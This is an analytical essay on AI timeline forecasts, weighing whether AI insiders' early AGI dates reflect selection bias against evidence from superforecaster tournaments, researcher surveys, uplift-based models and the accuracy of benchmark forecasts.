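Superforecasters used to be more sceptical than experts. In a follow-up to the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), they gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070, while the experts gave it 16%, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*.

That order has now reversed. LEAP's superforecasters and experts both give AGI an 80% chance, but the superforecasters' median date, if AGI does arrive, is three years earlier. They also expect AI to reach a nearer milestone sooner. It comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by the hours a human expert would need. The median superforecaster expects AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. Between LEAP's first and eighth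 waves, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, although their estimate is still slightly lower.

Superforecasters now roughly agree with LEAP's experts, which weakens a popular version of the critique, in which skilled forecasters with no stake in AI think the whole field is excitable. They do disagree with the safety leaders, whose median is at least 14 years earlier. Superforecasters are probably the best evidence for premise 3, because nobody chose them for their views on AI. But the premise is about comparable outsiders, and most superforecasters presumably know less about the newest models than people who work with them daily.

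Both groups may have changed their forecasts again since the spring. When the eighth wave began, the record on METR's measure was an hour and a half, and experts and superforecasters expected about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the wave closed, METR reported just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027. That year is the early end of a range, so it can't be compared with a median. The same month, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development, though people can want that without expecting AGI by any particular year.

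### Selection among the outsiders

Premise 4 holds that outsiders' forecasts are more trustworthy, so it matters how the outsiders ended up in these surveys. In 2023 AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 15% responded. That is a respectable rate for a survey of this size, but the opinions of the other 85% are unknown. To keep people's views from affecting whether they responded, AI Impacts described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and paid each respondent $50.

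AI Impacts also looked up details of many people who had not replied. Grace and colleagues conclude that most groups responded at similar rates, with two exceptions. Women were about two thirds as likely to take part as the average author, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But they made up only about a tenth of those invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the results much. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond, and those who did expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for this would make ESPAI's date earlier, and so closer to the insiders' forecasts.

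People alarmed about AI may be more likely to fill in surveys about it. AI Impacts thinks this probably happens, but only about 10% of respondents said that the effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. The median for the whole sample was the same, so enthusiasts for AI safety do not explain that figure. However, a survey could be representative on risk and still attract people with unusual timelines.

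None of these checks can detect selection that happened years before the invitation. People who publish at leading AI venues chose AI as a career, presumably in part because they expected the field to progress, and AI Impacts' own analysis of selection bias treats them as a partly selected group for this reason. Some of them also work in industry, and LEAP's experts include industry leaders alongside economists and policy researchers. When the same or similar people are on both sides of a comparison, the measured gap understates the difference between insiders and everyone else. Selection can also make outsiders' forecast dates later, since an economist who became convinced that AGI was five years away might well leave economics to work on it.

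## Replies from people with short timelines, and the forecasting record

Most defenders of short timelines accept that selection makes insiders' forecasts earlier. They dispute premise 4, which holds that outsiders' forecasts are the better guide, or should at least move our own forecasts later. Enough AI forecasts can now be checked against outcomes to give some idea of how accurate outsiders have been.

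### Bias outside the bubble

One defender of short timelines granted that selection shortens timelines in the AI safety community, but argued that other factors lengthen everyone else's. The defender said that people fear sounding like crackpots, enjoy sounding like sober sceptics, and mostly know little about the history of technology, and suspected that these factors were stronger overall than the ones inside the community. Another commenter said that funders tend to be generalists who favour economic arguments and may give too little weight to what specialists see.

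At least one of these pressures is real, since academics have described the fear of ridicule to interviewers. But nobody has measured how many years it adds to forecasts. If insiders lean early and outsiders lean late, the unbiased date probably lies between the safety leaders' 2033 and the LEAP experts' 2057 or so, though one could guess that without a theory of bias.

The charge that outsiders haven't studied the question is better supported. One commenter argued that if researchers' median shifts by 69 years when the wording changes, they haven't thought about AGI enough for that median to count. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters have been inconsistent too. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a questionnaire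 soon afterwards, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The definitions differed, but about 38% of them also agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, while only about 26% had given it even odds by 2070.

Inconsistency is a good reason to trust a forecast less, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is too early or too late. For a fair test, the safety leaders would also have to answer both of ESPAI's questions.

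### Judging the arguments

The same defender preferred to set the biases aside and work through the arguments about AGI directly. This is sensible, since an argument's quality doesn't depend on who thought of it. Sempere answers that counterarguments are scarce, so even a reader who weighs every available argument fairly may be working from a lopsided set.

Sempere describes how this works in conversation. Some proponents had remarked that each newcomer has a peculiar reason for rejecting the case for AI risk, and that the way to convince newcomers is to talk through their objections individually. Each newcomer then brings one objection to a community with years of prepared answers, and nobody considers the objections together. Suppose there are ten independent objections, each with a 5% chance of being fatal to the case. A proponent who hears them one at a time has good grounds for dismissing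 each, but the chance that at least one is fatal is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

One of Sempere's colleagues imagined a neuroscientist who thinks that making networks larger won't produce the relevant abilities, and an engineer who finds progress in machine learning rather plodding, both of whom leave instead of arguing. Their objections might well lose a debate today, but could do much better if the two spent years developing them. The colleague thought it more informative to ask whether people drift towards one side as they learn more.

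A critic of the essay replied that the hours spent on counterarguments matter more than whether a community has formed around them, and that academia rewards papers that show the limits of AI systems. This is a fair correction, but papers on what current models can't do rarely estimate when later models will be able to do it.

Sempere's answer also has a drawback. He acknowledged that he wasn't sure whether it left him any way of learning from other people's arguments. Anyone who discounts every argument for short timelines because of who found it will discount the sound ones too. Sempere's own approach is milder. He would add uncertainty to the probability that a model of AI timelines produces, which spreads the forecast out without necessarily making it later.

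### A constant bias and a rising trend

If insiders exaggerate by the same factor every year, the growth rate of their estimates is still accurate. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project relied on this reasoning when it updated its forecasts in 2026. The project forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so capable that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone comes before AGI, and the forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

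One of the project's methods uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method tracks the excess over 1 and assumes it doubles at a steady rate. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, estimated uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold increase, or a doubling about every two months. The project thinks staff probably overstate their uplift, but overstating the excess threefold in both surveys would not change the doubling time.

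The simplest version of the forecast is then

**months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]**

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a doubling time of five months, a present uplift of 2 and a required uplift of 20, which puts the required uplift 5 × log₂(19), or about 21, months away. A constant bias would affect the estimate of present uplift but not the doubling time. Using the staff's estimate of 4 instead of Kokotajlo's 2 would shorten the wait to about 13 months. A threefold exaggeration of the gain above baseline, from 1 to 3, therefore moves the date by only eight months, which is small compared with the gap of about two decades between safety leaders and LEAP's experts.

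A bias that grows between surveys distorts the estimate more. If staff were accurate in the earlier survey and exaggerated fourfold in the later one, the true excess grew from 0.25 to 0.75, and the doubling time was more than four months. The bias could easily grow, because people may get more excited with each new model, and a company that hires quickly may be surveying a more convinced workforce each time. Measurements from outside the labs also have a selection problem. METR found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

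The project also relies on opinion for an important input, the doubling time. It first adjusted the staff figures to account for an unusually strong model, which lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo then made the forecast later by choosing five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both sensed slower growth.

Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on uplift, revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete all produced nearly the same date. But the project's members chose the inputs themselves, and they concede they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen a simpler model's results before he chose his inputs for uplift.

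### Outsiders' forecasts are moving

Defenders of short timelines also point out that outsiders keep revising their dates towards the insiders'. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put a 74.8% chance on Bostrom affirming by 2100 that AGI exists, and linear interpolation between their figures for 2050 and 2100 reaches 50% in about 2077. By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters had a median of 2047, but that forecast used a different definition of AGI and assumed it would arrive this century.

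This reply is stronger than it may look, because someone who expects to hold a higher probability next year should raise it now. The direction of a good forecaster's next revision should therefore be unpredictable. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that outsiders update too slowly and should perhaps adopt now the estimate they are moving toward.

But they can't work out where that is from past revisions. The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which led many people to shorten their estimates, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. A single large surprise can keep shifting forecasts for years, because people respond to it at different speeds, and then the shifts stop. *Shrinking AGI timelines* also suggests that the forecasting site Metaculus, whose dates are much earlier than those of the 2022 superforecasters,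 may attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

Recent changes in forecasts have also been less uniform than the medians suggest. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists a second time to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, 15% raised their rating by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and 74% stayed within one level of their first rating.

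Insiders have also had to revise their forecasts. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has progressed at roughly 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Its earlier model predicted superhuman coding AI in December 2028. Lifland's own median at the time was 2030, which he now thinks looks closer to the truth. The error is in the direction that the selection argument predicts, but it is only a year or two.

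### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives the most direct comparison of skilled outsiders with specialists, because both groups answered the same questions under the same rules. It ran for four months, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

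| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The experts' probabilities were two to four times as high as the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence in the experts' favour if the questions were independent. But unexpectedly rapid improvement in language models drove all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

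ESPAI's respondents have made the same kind of mistake. AI could write simple Python code, one of the survey's milestones, before the date they had forecast.

Over all 38 questions in the tournament, however, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts also forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air. Superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

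In both fields, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did, as we would expect from premise 2 if hopeful people choose to work on a technology. Their optimism made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. The AI results still count against premise 4, because skilled outsiders expected progress to come later than it did on the subject in dispute. But these results can't show that insiders' dates for AGI are right, since someone who underestimated progress by 2025 could still be closer than the insiders about 2040.

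People's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views of long-term risk, so the institute couldn't use the scores to decide whose long-range judgement to trust. Individual forecasters of both kinds were also no more accurate than simply extending the current trend.

### A problem from the Millennium list

LEAP's second wave included a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, which are much harder than Olympiad problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of the seven, and only one had been solved by mid-2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to solve one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. They answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025.

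Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the experts' medians were 10%, 20% and 60%. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures for each date; the superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5%. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems.

The forecasts for the early dates are low partly because the question depends on a report from the Clay Institute, whose rules require at least two years to pass after publication before it awards a prize. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave 2027 only a 2% chance for this reason. The Riemann proof can't meet the two-year rule before late 2028, so the question is still open, and on a strict reading low forecasts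 for 2027 will prove correct.

The two-year rule can hardly explain the forecasts for 2040. The median expert gave AI only a 60% chance of making such a contribution by then, and a quarter of the experts gave it less than about 30%. Some of them had argued that current AI could only apply known techniques, or that deep mathematical creativity needed an entirely new approach. The Riemann proof weakens these arguments, which people often also give for expecting AGI late.

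The panel disagreed about how much weight to give a prediction by an interested insider, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he had said that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within about eighteen months. Press reports later suggested he meant the Navier–Stokes problem, on the motion of fluids. Panellists with high forecasts often cited the remark, while those with low ones mostly left it out or dismissed it as corporate talk. Mayland called it the biggest influence on his forecast, which was 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2030 figure was about twice the median superforecaster's. The Riemann proof makes his figure look better than the median, although the proof came from a different company and a few months later than Hassabis had suggested.

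The industry professionals on the panel gave much the same forecasts as the other experts, so working in the industry did not by itself make people more hopeful. AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence about the rest of the economy, because a computer can check a proof and few jobs have results that are so easy to verify.

### Good benchmark forecasts and AGI dates

The AI 2025 survey directly tested people with short timelines by having them forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, recruited 421 forecasters, largely through social media and its newsletter, and Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so their timelines were close to those of AI safety insiders.

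| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems, where 1 matches human experts | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
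| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents' forecasts were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on the other two, whereas a group swayed by hype would have overestimated the results. The respondents also greatly underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI calculated that even with the correct figure, tripling revenue in a year, which was at the top of many respondents' range, would have given only about $19 billion.

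The error about public attention fits the bubble critique best, because people who talk about AI all day may well assume that everyone else is starting to. Epoch AI warns against reading much into this error, as many respondents may have just picked a small round number. *AI 2027* also made its largest error on public attention.

Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. Their mean scores were −0.014 and +0.059 respectively, on a leaderboard running from around −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time. However, about four fifths of the later group expected HLMI by 2040, so most of them had short timelines too.

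Even a broader sample might have shown no difference, because people who expect the same benchmark scores can disagree about what those scores imply for AGI. Lifland had a median of about 2031 for AGI when Ege Erdil was arguing that it was decades away, and a crucial disagreement between them was over how much can be inferred from benchmark scores about progress towards it. If both expect a score of 40% and the actual score is 40.7%, neither has any reason to move towards the other's timeline.

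RE-Bench's tasks resemble AI research, but they are tidy, give quick feedback and seldom require a person to work on several things at once. Real research involves millions of lines of code and goals that change along the way. One forecaster may think that AI that beats experts on RE-Bench will soon automate research, while another may think that automating the messier work will take twenty years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The revenue figures, however, suggest that models are becoming useful faster than that.

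Questions about AI's effects outside the laboratory would separate the two camps better, and the 2022 tournament included several that resolve in 2030. One is about the share of people in rich countries who have or want a job. Another is whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts gave it 9%, though only five of the experts answered.
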